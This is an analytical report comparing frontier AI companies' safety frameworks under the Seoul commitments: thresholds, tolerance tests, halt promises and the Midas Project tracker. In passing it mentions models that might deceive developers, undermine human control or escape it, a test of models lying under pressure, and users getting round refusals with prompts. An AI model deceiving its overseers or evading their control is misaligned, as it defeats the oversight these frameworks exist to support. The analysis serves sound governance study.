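In the first stage, the developer runs cheap public benchmarks before releasing a model. Some measure general ability, such as answering questions, mathematics and programming. Others are rough proxies for dangerous skills, such as following laboratory protocols or finding software vulnerabilities. The developer fills in a maximum score for each benchmark, well below what leading models achieved in early 2024. If its models stay below every maximum, and it has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data, it can treat them as safe with respect to catastrophic risk.

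Once a model reaches one of the limits, the second stage requires the developer to test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and to halt development or deployment if its safeguards are inadequate. The template also has blanks where the company can explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of intolerable risk, both of which paragraph II requests.

METR warns that simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to danger and that the second stage may be too thin for companies at the frontier. But the first stage costs little for a company well behind the frontier. It also addresses the main practical weakness of the "not frontier" defence, which is that outsiders cannot tell when it stops being true. A company that relies on being behind should be able to show that it is, and say what it will do when it catches up.

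The defence excuses some companies more than others. It fits Samsung's on-device models well. It also has some force for IBM, which announced in August 2026 that it would build OpenAI's frontier models into its consulting work (IBM, 2026), although using another company's models doesn't prove that IBM's own are weak. How far it excuses Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax and 01.AI depends on how their models compared with the leading ones at the time, a comparison that a published framework would have contained.

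Mistral can no longer easily argue that its models are behind the frontier. In October 2026 it introduced Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, under the heading "Frontier performance". Mistral mostly compares the model with other open models, and Large 4 still trails the best closed models in some areas. Mistral and the data company Surge AI ran a blind comparison of coding quality, in which Large 4 scored 3.74 out of 5, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 3.60, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 4.22. A strict reader could therefore place both Mistral and Z.ai somewhat behind the frontier in coding.

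In cybersecurity, however, Mistral reports that Large 4 ranks among the world's top five models on an independent index of finding and fixing security flaws. On one test, which requires a model to reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it, Large 4 scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model. Its lead is partly due to several top closed models refusing to attempt the task, and Mistral argues with some justification that defenders need to do this kind of work. Before releasing the weights, the company had security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities test the model, which is in the spirit of paragraph I.

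Mistral released Large 4 for download on 29 October (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026). Both attackers and defenders can use a model that reproduces vulnerabilities, and most of the published frameworks cover cyberattacks. Mistral has no known public threshold for cyberattacks, so outsiders cannot tell what test result, if any, would have led it to withhold the weights.

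## How many frameworks defined an intolerable risk

Eight of the twelve published frameworks defined an intolerable risk by naming a level of danger that the company would not accept without stronger safeguards. These came from eight of the twenty signatories, including seven of the original sixteen. None of the eight companies defined all its thresholds clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether a model had crossed them. None stated how much risk it accepts in terms of both the severity and the probability of harm.

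METR's count in March 2025 was slightly higher. It found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The extra one is xAI's, which does not qualify on a close reading because xAI had not yet chosen its thresholds.

The counts here use the texts in force in February 2025 and could differ for later versions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all revised their frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's index.

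Microsoft's change log dates the first version of its framework to 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit. One copy of xAI's draft has 10 February in its title, which suggests that the file dated 20 February replaced an earlier one. If xAI published that copy on 10 February, the best estimate of the number of frameworks delivered on time rises from nine to ten.

### How the companies drew the line

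Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Magic and G42 all tie their safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines a capability threshold as "a prespecified level of AI capability" at which the company has to upgrade its protections. It sets one threshold for weapons and one for AI research. A model reaches the research threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks. It couldn't yet tell where the threshold should be or which safeguards it should require, so it promised to keep investigating.

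Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines seven "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Five concern misuse, and two concern models that might deliberately undermine human control. For the higher of those two, the framework lists only "future work" under mitigations. Google also promised an "alert threshold" for its early warning tests.

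Amazon's framework sets "Critical Capability Thresholds". METR quotes a passage from it saying that when a model crosses one, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". G42 sets thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks, at which a model "requires substantially enhanced safeguards". Magic is more tentative and offers "high-level, illustrative capability levels that would require strong mitigations".

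OpenAI and Microsoft grade each danger as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI grades cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and allows only "models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below" to be deployed. A model that still scores high can be developed further. Microsoft uses nearly the same scale for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and also requires a score of low or medium after mitigation. Its upper levels usually depend on whether the model provides "a meaningful uplift" to an attacker.

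OpenAI and Microsoft sensibly score a model a second time with its safeguards on. This gives them at least a rough way to decide when safeguards have made a dangerous capability acceptable.

Meta's framework lists catastrophic outcomes and, under each, threat scenarios that could lead to it. Its thresholds depend on "the extent to which frontier AI would uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. A model reaches the critical threshold if it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot make it safer, at which point Meta says it will stop development. The lower levels, high and moderate, depend on how much the model helps towards a scenario. This design is closer to what the signatories promised than a bare list of capabilities, because it connects the model to a harm that people would recognise as intolerable. The word "uniquely" weakens it, since one could argue that a model does not uniquely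 enable an attack if a rival's model would do just as well.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) relies on test scores. It has a table of six public benchmarks on biology and cybersecurity with a column headed "Threshold", and every entry in that column is "X%" followed by an example in brackets. For a test of practical virology skills the example is 15 per cent, next to reference scores of 22.1 per cent for expert virologists and 35.4 per cent for the best language models of January 2025. For a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge it is 65 per cent, where GPT-4 scored 82.2. xAI says that it intends to choose the benchmarks and set the thresholds "in a future version". The whole draft applies only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop.

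xAI's example scores are well below what existing models could already achieve. That makes sense if they are targets for a model with its safeguards switched on, and xAI does treat safeguards as adequate only when the scores fall within the thresholds. But a model that has learned to refuse alarming questions will score badly on such a test, and that shows little about what it would do for someone who had found a way round the refusals. The example for honesty is also generous. On a test of whether a model lies under pressure, the placeholder is lying in fewer than 50 per cent of cases.

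Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver are the three without capability thresholds. Cohere rates harms by likelihood and severity. NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from MR1 to MR5, which according to METR depends on the model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. No score rules a model out, but higher scores bring stricter requirements, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces. At MR1 and MR2, engineers document their test results. At MR3, they also document the mitigations, and someone reviews the file periodically. MR4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from a business unit leader. MR5 requires approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee.

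METR finds that Naver has conditions for withholding a model from release, but finds no level of capability tied to them.

### Three tests

Whether a framework "has thresholds" depends on how strictly one defines a threshold. Three increasingly strict tests distinguish the frameworks better than a single yes-or-no test.

To pass the *trigger test*, a framework only has to name a threshold that leads to a stated response. To pass the *outsider test*, it must define the threshold so that someone outside the company with full access to the model could tell whether the model had crossed it. Under the Seoul text, this "should be possible to assess". Raman and colleagues, in their recommendations from the University of California, Berkeley, offer a usable standard: "multiple evaluators with access to the same resources would agree". To pass the *tolerance test*, the company must state the risk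 it accepts as a severity and a probability. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example that would pass: a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI.

The verdicts in the table are judgements based on the frameworks' wording, and a stricter or more lenient reader could judge some frameworks differently. "In part" means that at least one threshold includes a quantity or level of performance that an outsider could measure.

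| Company | Design | Trigger test | Outsider test | Tolerance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | Pass | In part | Fail |
| Google | Capability thresholds | Pass | In part | Fail |
| Amazon | Capability thresholds | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Magic | Capability thresholds, illustrative | Pass | In part | Fail |
| G42 | Capability thresholds | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| OpenAI | Graded levels | Pass | In part | Fail; severity only |
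| Microsoft | Graded levels | Pass | In part | Fail |
| Meta | Outcomes and threat scenarios | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| NVIDIA | Model risk scores | Pass, but no level is intolerable | Fail | Fail |
| xAI | Benchmark scores | Fail; scores not chosen | Fail | Fail; severity only |
| Cohere | Likelihood and severity ratings | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Naver | Conditions for release | Fail | Fail | Fail |
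| **Passes** | | **9 of 12** | **0 of 12; 5 in part** | **0 of 12** |

Nine frameworks pass the trigger test. METR also counted nine, but its list includes xAI instead of NVIDIA. NVIDIA passes only because its scores trigger responses. A model with the highest score can still go ahead if the committee agrees, so the framework does not define any risk as intolerable. Eight is therefore the better answer.

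This count includes Magic but not xAI, even though Magic's levels are only illustrative, because Magic describes a situation it considers dangerous, for example that "a non-expert malicious actor can synthesize a viable pandemic agent" with the model's help. People can disagree about whether a model has reached that point, but xAI's "X%" leaves the level unspecified, so no one can judge whether a model has reached it. xAI did define one level in plain terms, saying that its model, Grok, would apply heightened safeguards to requests with a foreseeable risk of mass casualties. That rule covers how Grok handles users' requests and sets no limit on the model itself.

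### What an outsider could check

The five partial passes on the outsider test come mostly from thresholds on autonomy and AI research, where companies can count or time things.

Anthropic's threshold for accelerating AI progress is the most explicit. It relies on "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic estimates that between 2018 and early 2024 the computing power used for leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms multiplied this by 2.8 and improvements made after training by another 3, for total growth of about 35-fold a year. A model crosses the threshold if it causes two years of such progress in one year, which means growth of 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, rounded by Anthropic to about 1,000-fold. An outsider can follow every step, though the last of the three factors is an informal estimate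 and Anthropic describes measuring effective compute as an open research question.

Google has a similar threshold, set at AI progress of about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. A model reaches one of Google's cyberattack thresholds if it cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024. One of OpenAI's signs of critical autonomy is a model finding and validating a twofold improvement in computing efficiency on its own. Microsoft distinguishes medium from high autonomy partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete, with "a few hours" of human labour at medium and "multiple days' worth" at high, so a task that takes a person one full working day falls between the two. Magic's partial pass is the least certain, and rests on METR's observation that the company, like xAI, relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

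None of the thresholds for biological or chemical weapons that METR reproduces contains a number. A practical reason is that companies cannot let volunteers build a weapon to see whether the model helps. They have to use substitutes, such as written tests and harmless laboratory work, and then judge how well the results predict whether the model would help someone build a real weapon.

Anthropic's policy used to be easier for outsiders to check. IAPS quotes an earlier threshold for autonomous replication, which a model reached by passing half of a set of tasks at least one time in ten. Any competent tester could apply that threshold, but IAPS objected that the figure was hard to translate into a risk to society. That objection is fair, because being easy to check isn't all that matters in a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint", because it no longer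 believed that those capabilities called for stronger safeguards. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance. The company must now argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, and if it can't, it has to treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic said that fixed tests can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change made the policy harder for outsiders to check, though it may well have made it safer in practice.

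### How much risk is acceptable

OpenAI and xAI come closest to passing the tolerance test, because each quantifies the harm. OpenAI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or the death or severe harm of many people. xAI's draft focuses on events with more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Although the two companies had signed the same promise about "severe" risks, xAI's threshold for economic damage is at least a hundred times lower than OpenAI's.

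Neither xAI nor OpenAI attaches a probability. xAI writes of a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which could mean one in ten or one in a million. OpenAI's figures also don't work as a limit. They define which risks the framework covers, while the decision to release a model depends on the graded levels. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes this as a general pattern. It says risk thresholds are "often implicit" and do not rest on measured harm, so readers have to infer them from a company's responses, such as restricting access or delaying a release.

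### One model, three frameworks

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives serious help towards a known biological weapon to someone with an undergraduate science degree but no weapons experience. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all have a threshold for almost exactly this case.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level reached | Weapons threshold | High | High |
| Deciding words | "significantly" help | "meaningfully improved assistance" | "meaningful uplift" |
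| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines | Tools available now, including open models |
| What follows | Stronger security and protection against misuse | No release until safeguards bring the score down to medium | Further review and mitigations, down to low or medium |

The three companies appear to agree. They worry about the same kind of person and the same kind of weapon, and all require stronger safeguards before release. They also make similar distinctions between risk levels. OpenAI and Microsoft rate a model as medium risk if it only helps existing experts with a known weapon, and critical if it would give the same help to people with hardly any training.

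Anthropic and Microsoft measure a model's help against different baselines. Anthropic compares it with what an attacker could have found online in 2023, assuming that the attacker has funding and up to a year. That baseline stays fixed as AI improves. Microsoft compares it with the tools currently available, including models that anyone can download. If a freely available model already gave the science graduate the same help, Microsoft could reasonably conclude that its own model added little and belonged at a lower level, while Anthropic's threshold would still apply. The same model, with the same test results, could therefore exceed Anthropic's threshold but not Microsoft's, and the gap between the baselines would widen as open models improved.

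Anthropic also treats a model as above the threshold when it cannot show that the model is safely below it. The other two frameworks have no such default, so their companies have more freedom to interpret ambiguous results in their own favor.

It also matters what counts as "significant" or "meaningful". Researchers usually test this with an uplift study, comparing how one group performs a task with the model and another without it. OpenAI's framework outlines such a study in a sample scorecard, in which students with some biology coursework use either a search engine alone or a search engine and the model. The scorecard gives the results as "X%" because it is only a template, but the framework does not provide the figure anywhere else.

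If the students with the model scored 10 per cent higher, experts could disagree about how much that mattered. Raman and colleagues mention a 10 per cent increase on a single measure, such as accuracy, as a change that could be detectable without being significant. Another expert might find the same increase alarming, particularly if it came at the step where most novices fail. None of the three frameworks includes a standard that would settle the disagreement, so the decision is left to the company, which has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

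This already mattered in early 2025. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that its deep research model, before mitigations, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. OpenAI therefore placed the model below its "high" threshold. OpenAI may have been right, and it deserves credit for publishing a finding that invited scrutiny. But outsiders had no figure they could use to check whether the model was below the threshold, or by how much.

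The frameworks from Amazon, Google and G42 also leave room for interpretation. A model reaches Google's weapons threshold if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so produce a "substantial increase" in that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Applying this threshold requires judging both how much assistance is significant and how large an increase is substantial. G42's threshold for novel weapons depends on "substantially greater potential for damage". Amazon's framework is vague about the response, because the company decides which safeguards are "appropriate".

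### Did the companies explain their choices?

The signatories also promised to explain how they had decided on their thresholds. OpenAI's beta does this best, although OpenAI wrote it five months before the Seoul summit. It gives a "rationale for threshold" for each of its sixteen levels. For example, OpenAI rates helping experts make known weapons as only medium risk, because they already have the expertise and a reputation to lose. It rates helping people with basic training as high risk, because that would greatly increase the number of people who could make such weapons. OpenAI itself calls its current levels "speculative".

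Google traces the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and sets each critical level at the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. It describes these levels as conservative, but says it is unclear how far the capabilities would lead to harm in the real world. Google also explains the security it recommends at each level, and is unusually candid about the drawbacks. For cyberattacks, it recommends fairly modest protection of the model weights, partly because stricter security would slow innovation and partly because defenders might benefit from the same capabilities.

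Anthropic says it chose which dangers to cover by commissioning research and consulting specialists, expert forecasters and other companies. It admits in a footnote about weapons that "we are uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Instead of a threshold, it keeps a list of particular capabilities that would lead it to act. It considers the list sensitive, and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

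Microsoft reports that internal and external experts advised it on which capabilities to track. It explains why its thresholds are qualitative, but not why it chose each one. Each of Meta's thresholds refers to a scenario that Meta thinks could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and this link serves as the explanation. xAI prints reference scores that would have helped explain its thresholds, but they sit beside placeholders because it set no thresholds.

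The frameworks contain less evidence of the promised input from trusted actors and home governments. Anthropic and Microsoft mention outside experts, but Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI do not mention any contribution from the American government to the choice of thresholds. This is unsurprising for OpenAI, whose framework predates the Seoul commitments.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies have produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification", and that the outcome is fragmented. This is a fair description of the group, though a little harsh on OpenAI's beta, which justified every level.

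### What a good threshold would contain

Raman and colleagues had set out to help companies define intolerable risks. They published a first draft in November 2024, held a workshop on it in December and issued the final recommendations in February 2025. A company writing its framework that winter could therefore have used the draft.

They mainly advise leaving a margin of safety. A company should set its threshold where a model makes a "substantial" difference to an attacker, before the difference becomes severe. If the company plans to release a model's weights, they suggest setting the threshold well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway. But a threshold shouldn't be so low that any detectable effect counts as intolerable, because companies would then have a reason not to look for small effects.

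They also want uncertainty to count against the model. If an uplift study produces a range of plausible results, a cautious company checks that the top of the range, not just the average, is below the threshold. If the range overlaps the threshold, the company needs a larger study.

They side more with Anthropic's approach to baselines than with Microsoft's. Comparing a new model with other models can be informative, but a company that relies only on this comparison will accept each slightly more dangerous release because it accepted the last one. They call this "a slippery slope". The problem is worst for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

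Two further recommendations by Raman and colleagues conflict with what companies had written. They argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because users can get round nearly all of them with clever prompts or remove them by further training. OpenAI and Microsoft, however, base release decisions on the score with safeguards in place. Raman and colleagues also argue that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, but xAI wrote in its draft that the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark", and gave the example of a model that helps defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers.

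Finally, they recommend rating the severity and likelihood of each harm on graded scales, such as 0 to 10 deaths, then 11 to 100, and so on. They do not think companies alone should decide where on the scale a risk becomes intolerable, and they cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

All this would improve on the frameworks of February 2025, but the thresholds that Raman and colleagues propose have the same problem. Their threshold for weapons is a model that is "substantially more useful than baseline sources" for malicious use, and a company could dispute the meaning of "substantially" as easily as that of "significantly". Their more precise example, for AI that accelerates research, uses placeholders, with a y per cent increase in speed and a z per cent increase in the likelihood of losing control. They acknowledge this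 and state that they are not drawing the red lines themselves. Still, it is telling that they also left the numbers blank, since they have no model to sell and their guide is the most detailed available.

### Were numbers possible?

The companies reply that the science did not yet support firmer thresholds. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as offering flexibility "at a time of nascent and evolving understanding". Anthropic considers the science of testing too immature to determine how large a safety buffer should be. Raman and colleagues partly agree. They write that risk estimates for rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range when a company needs a specific cutoff. They recommend aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds and erring on the side of safety.

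The reply is a convincing defence of leaving out probabilities. No one in February 2025 could have shown that a model raised the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points rather than 0.1. A company that published such a figure would have been making it up, and the figure could have done harm by making a decision to release the model seem better justified than it was.

This is a weaker defence of the failures on the outsider test, because a company doesn't need to know the probability of a catastrophe to announce what result would make it stop and add safeguards. It could describe the uplift study it will run, who will take part, what it will compare the model with, and how large an improvement it will treat as significant. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but a company can publish a number, explain where it came from and admit which parts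 are guesswork, as Anthropic did for AI progress. xAI's table at least has a column for such a figure.

Anthropic's objection that tests go out of date is reasonable, but the Seoul text already let companies revise their frameworks openly.

The harder objection is that a detailed public list of the biological capabilities that worry a company would also help anyone who wanted to misuse its model. That is a good reason to keep some details private, but Anthropic's plan to share its list with government institutes suggests a solution. The Seoul text leaves open who should make the assessment, so an institute with the list, the agreed pass mark and access to the model could make it and publish only the result.

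## Whether the frameworks bound companies to stop

Six of the twelve published frameworks contained a firm promise to halt development in at least some circumstances. Two more contained only a promise to withhold a dangerous model from release, and the other four left the decision open or contained no such promise. Some of the promises came with conditions not found in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments.

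Under paragraph IV, a company commits "not to develop or deploy" a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risk below its threshold. The UK government included this commitment in the summary at the top of its May 2024 press release. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio singled out the companies' commitments to halt models that present extreme risks "until they can make them safe".

### What each company said it would do

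The table uses the versions in force in February 2025. For Microsoft, G42, Magic, Amazon, Naver and NVIDIA, the wording comes from METR, which still quoted their original texts in December 2025. "None named" means the provision itself names no decision-maker.

| Company | At a breach | Operative words | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Halt development and release | "we will pause development and deployment" | None named |
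| OpenAI | Halt development at critical; withhold release at high | "can be developed further"; "can be deployed" | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse |
| Meta | Halt development at critical; withhold release at high | "we will stop development"; "Do not release" | A leadership team |
| Anthropic | Halt training; withdraw the model | "we will pause training"; "we will de-deploy the model" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
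| G42 | Halt development if security falls short | "must be paused" | None named |
| Magic | Halt development | "we will halt further model development" | None named |
| Amazon | Withhold release | "we will not deploy the model" | None named |
| Naver | Withhold release | "should not be deployed" | None named |
| Google | Review and decide | "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" | Internal governance bodies |
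| NVIDIA | Review and decide | "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | A committee, for the highest risk score |
| xAI | Optional procedures | "could be used" | None named |
| Cohere | No halt provision in METR's survey | – | – |

Microsoft's single sentence comes closest to matching paragraph IV. It commits the company to pausing both development and deployment until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk".

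OpenAI's beta framework illustrates a halt with an imaginary case. In it, staff discover a better way of prompting the company's models, and a new forecast puts the risk of cyberattacks at critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. After an internal safety panel and the chief executive accept the forecast, OpenAI stops training that model until its safeguards can keep the risk at high or below. This is stricter than paragraph IV, because the halt comes before the model is dangerous. But OpenAI calls pausing a "last resort", allows work that improves safety to continue during a halt, and counts restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible mitigation.

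Anthropic also went beyond paragraph IV in one respect. If it can't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it first looks for a quicker measure that gives the same assurance, such as moving the model weights to an isolated network. If that fails, it will replace the model with a weaker one or, where the problem is security, delete the weights. It will also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security is good enough. Training can then resume even if protections against misuse are not ready. That is reasonable for weapons risks, since outsiders can't misuse a model that nobody has released or stolen.

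G42 likewise pauses development only when security falls short. If its protections against misuse are inadequate, deployment "must be restricted", which could mean releasing the model to fewer users rather than withholding it entirely.

Magic's trigger is unusually easy to check. If Magic lacks a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities when a model scores above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it halts development until it has one. If those tests reveal a danger, pausing is an option for "the worst case".

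Amazon's and Naver's frameworks include only half of the promise, since they do not stop the companies from developing a model further. According to METR, stopping development matters because thieves could take the weights of an unreleased model, and because developers can detect some dangers, such as a model that deceives them, only during training.

Google is harder to classify. If the available safeguards may not be enough, its response plan "may involve" a hold, so Google remains free to continue. One could group Google with the companies that withhold release, because it requires an approved safety case for general release, but that requirement doesn't cover limited releases or further development.

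METR's totals are higher. It finds that nine frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and that eight, including Google's and NVIDIA's, set conditions for halting development. It also quotes later versions of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The named decision-makers all work for the companies or sit on their boards. At OpenAI, leadership can decide without the safety panel, but the board can overrule leadership, and by February 2025 a board committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must tell the board and an external trust before proceeding, but don't need approval from either. The LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* includes the objection that the evidence goes to a chief executive who is "hugely incentivized" to deploy. The objection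 is fair, but it applies equally to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which lets each company assess its own residual risk.

### What the conditions allow

Meta's best-known qualification limits only its security measures and leaves its promise to stop development intact. When a model reaches the critical threshold, Meta promises security against theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", according to AGORA's copy of the framework. Meta could therefore halt work on a critical model but leave its weights exposed because better protection cost too much, and a thief could then cause the harm that the halt was meant to prevent. Paragraph III of the Seoul commitments calls for "robust security controls" on unreleased weights and makes no allowance for cost. Meta applies the qualification only to its most dangerous models, and the security requirement one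 level down has no such limit.

The "uniquely enable" test does more to weaken the promise to stop. It is met only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so Meta could keep developing a dangerous model if a rival had an equally dangerous one. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* asks whether the test would also be unmet if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon. Meta later replaced the wording with "substantially contribute".

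Meta can also reclassify a model that has reached the critical threshold. It pauses development and checks whether other obstacles still stand between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If they do, Meta adds them to the framework as new scenarios and reassesses the model, which can then move down to "high". This has some logic, since an attacker who completes one step may still fail at the next. But paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", and Meta would be redrawing its threshold after a particular model had reached it.

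Google's condition is much broader. Google writes that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry applies them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google could therefore leave a dangerous model without the planned safeguards because its competitors had none. Google doesn't say which competitors count, how similar their protocols must be, or who decides. By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework in March 2025, so Google already had grounds to invoke the condition. In the third version of its framework, Google keeps the argument about collective adoption but drops the quoted sentence from that passage.

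Under its marginal-risk clause, which is in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasons that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It could therefore train or release a model above the threshold with weaker protection than it had promised, whereas paragraph IV would require it to stop.

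In return, Anthropic accepts obligations that Google does not. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. The footnote is attached to the rule on changing the policy, which requires the board to approve a change and Anthropic to publish it before it takes effect. By February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a separate appendix for commitments related to competitors.

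xAI's draft, with its procedures that only "could be used", has the weakest wording and binds the company to nothing. The final version changed this to "may utilize", as METR's quotation shows, which is no firmer. xAI was also willing to let benefits outweigh a bad benchmark result, whereas Meta weighs benefits only for models below its critical threshold. Paragraph IV doesn't mention benefits at all.

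### Does a conditional promise count?

Tyler Johnston runs a public tracker of the Seoul commitments and posts on LessWrong as tylerjohnston. In February 2025, he argued that a company that promises only what is commercially practicable might as well promise a million dollars to anyone who asks, because it will pay only when paying suits it. He asked whether he had missed a passage in the Seoul text that let companies abandon their promises if others were doing worse. If there was none, he doubted that policies with such disclaimers could fulfil a commitment. He did not object to companies publishing non-binding intentions if they labelled them as non-binding.

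Paragraph VII of the Seoul text contains a commercial exception, which lets companies withhold sensitive business information from the public. The drafters evidently knew how to write such an exception and did not put one in paragraph IV, which contains the promise to stop. Johnston's objection is therefore strong against Google. It is weaker against Meta's "commercially practicable", which conflicts with paragraph III but leaves the promise to stop intact.

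The companies reasonably reply that one developer's restraint may achieve little if the others carry on. This is clearest for security. If two companies have models that can automate AI research and only one spends heavily on protecting its weights, a foreign intelligence service will steal from the other. The careful company will have slowed its own work without stopping anyone from getting the capability. Google recommends exceptionally strong security for such models but insists that the whole field must adopt it.

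Stopping development makes the problem worse, because the company most willing to stop is probably also the most careful, and it would leave frontier development to less careful rivals. South Korea's minister Lee made a related point in Seoul, saying that no country or company could ensure AI safety alone.

The strength of the argument depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so if four companies already offer one, a fifth company's restraint changes little. Accidents are different, because every model that might escape human control adds its own risk. If five companies each posed an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 4.9 per cent. If one stopped and the other four continued, the risk would fall to about 3.9 per cent, a reduction of about a fifth. Anthropic's clause rests on the assumption that the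 company's own contribution to the risk would be small, which may be true of weapons but not of accidents.

A conditional promise can still be useful. If every company promises to stop if the others do, and each can verify what the others are doing, they can all stop without falling behind. The Seoul commitments might have worked this way, since sixteen companies made the same promise on the same day. But each company's condition has to be clear enough for the others to know when they have met it. Anthropic describes its condition reasonably well, while Google's is too vague for a competitor to rely on.

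The companies can also point to the Seoul text, under which their approaches "may evolve" because the science is evolving. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed this flexibility when the company signed. The passage refers to the approaches in paragraphs I to VIII, which include the promise to stop, so a company could argue that even this promise was open to revision. But the stated reason for revision is the evolving science, not a competitor's recklessness. The provision also requires public updates, so it supports a company that later revises its framework openly but does little to justify a first version that already reserves the right not to follow it.

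Anthropic's clause fits this provision fairly well, because the company would have to publish the change, although the reason for the change would be a competitor's conduct. Google's condition doesn't fit, because Google could decline to adopt its own protocols without revising anything. xAI can't rely on the provision either, because it had made no firm promise that could evolve.

Meta has a better defence of its "uniquely enable" test. A footnote to the Seoul commitments lets companies define thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", and the availability of equally dangerous models is arguably one. On that reading, Meta chose a very high threshold, as paragraph II allowed, and promised to stop if a model reached it. Microsoft did something similar by measuring its models against the tools already available. The footnote doesn't cover Meta's power to change the threshold after a model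 has reached it, and Meta would need to explain such a change publicly.

Going by the wording alone, Microsoft and OpenAI fulfilled paragraph IV. Anthropic and Meta fulfilled most of it, with exceptions they disclosed. G42 and Magic promised to halt development only in narrower circumstances, and Amazon and Naver promised only to withhold release. Google, NVIDIA, xAI and Cohere did not promise to stop development.

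## The first outside verdicts in February 2025

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, was the first outsider to judge the whole group. It published its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It judged that six of the sixteen original signatories had fulfilled every part of their promise, four had fulfilled part of it, and six had not fulfilled it. The British, South Korean and French governments are not known to have published any assessments.

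### The tracker and its results

Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, made the tracker. He is the critic who doubted that month whether Meta's and Google's disclaimers were compatible with a commitment. The tracker covers only the companies that signed in May 2024, so it leaves out Magic, NVIDIA, MiniMax and 01.AI.

It records whether each company publicly fulfilled every component of the Seoul promise, did so in part, or did not, and separately gives each a letter grade for quality. He explained on LessWrong, posting as tylerjohnston, that the grades reflect the policies as written and, where there is evidence, as implemented.

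The Midas Project (2025) announced the results in a press release on 19 February. It described the promise as a duty to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies by the deadline, which makes the intolerable-risk thresholds central. Ten of the sixteen companies had fallen short on at least one component. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

The release names only three of the ten that fell short: Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. METR's index suggests where most of the others belong. Of the sixteen original signatories, METR lists ten with a published framework and six without, and the tracker also has ten companies that fulfilled at least part of the promise and six that did not. If these are the same companies, the groups look like this:

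| Verdict | Number | Probable members |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled every component | 6 | Six of these eight: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Fulfilled in part | 4 | Meta, xAI and the other two of the eight |
| Not fulfilled | 6 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

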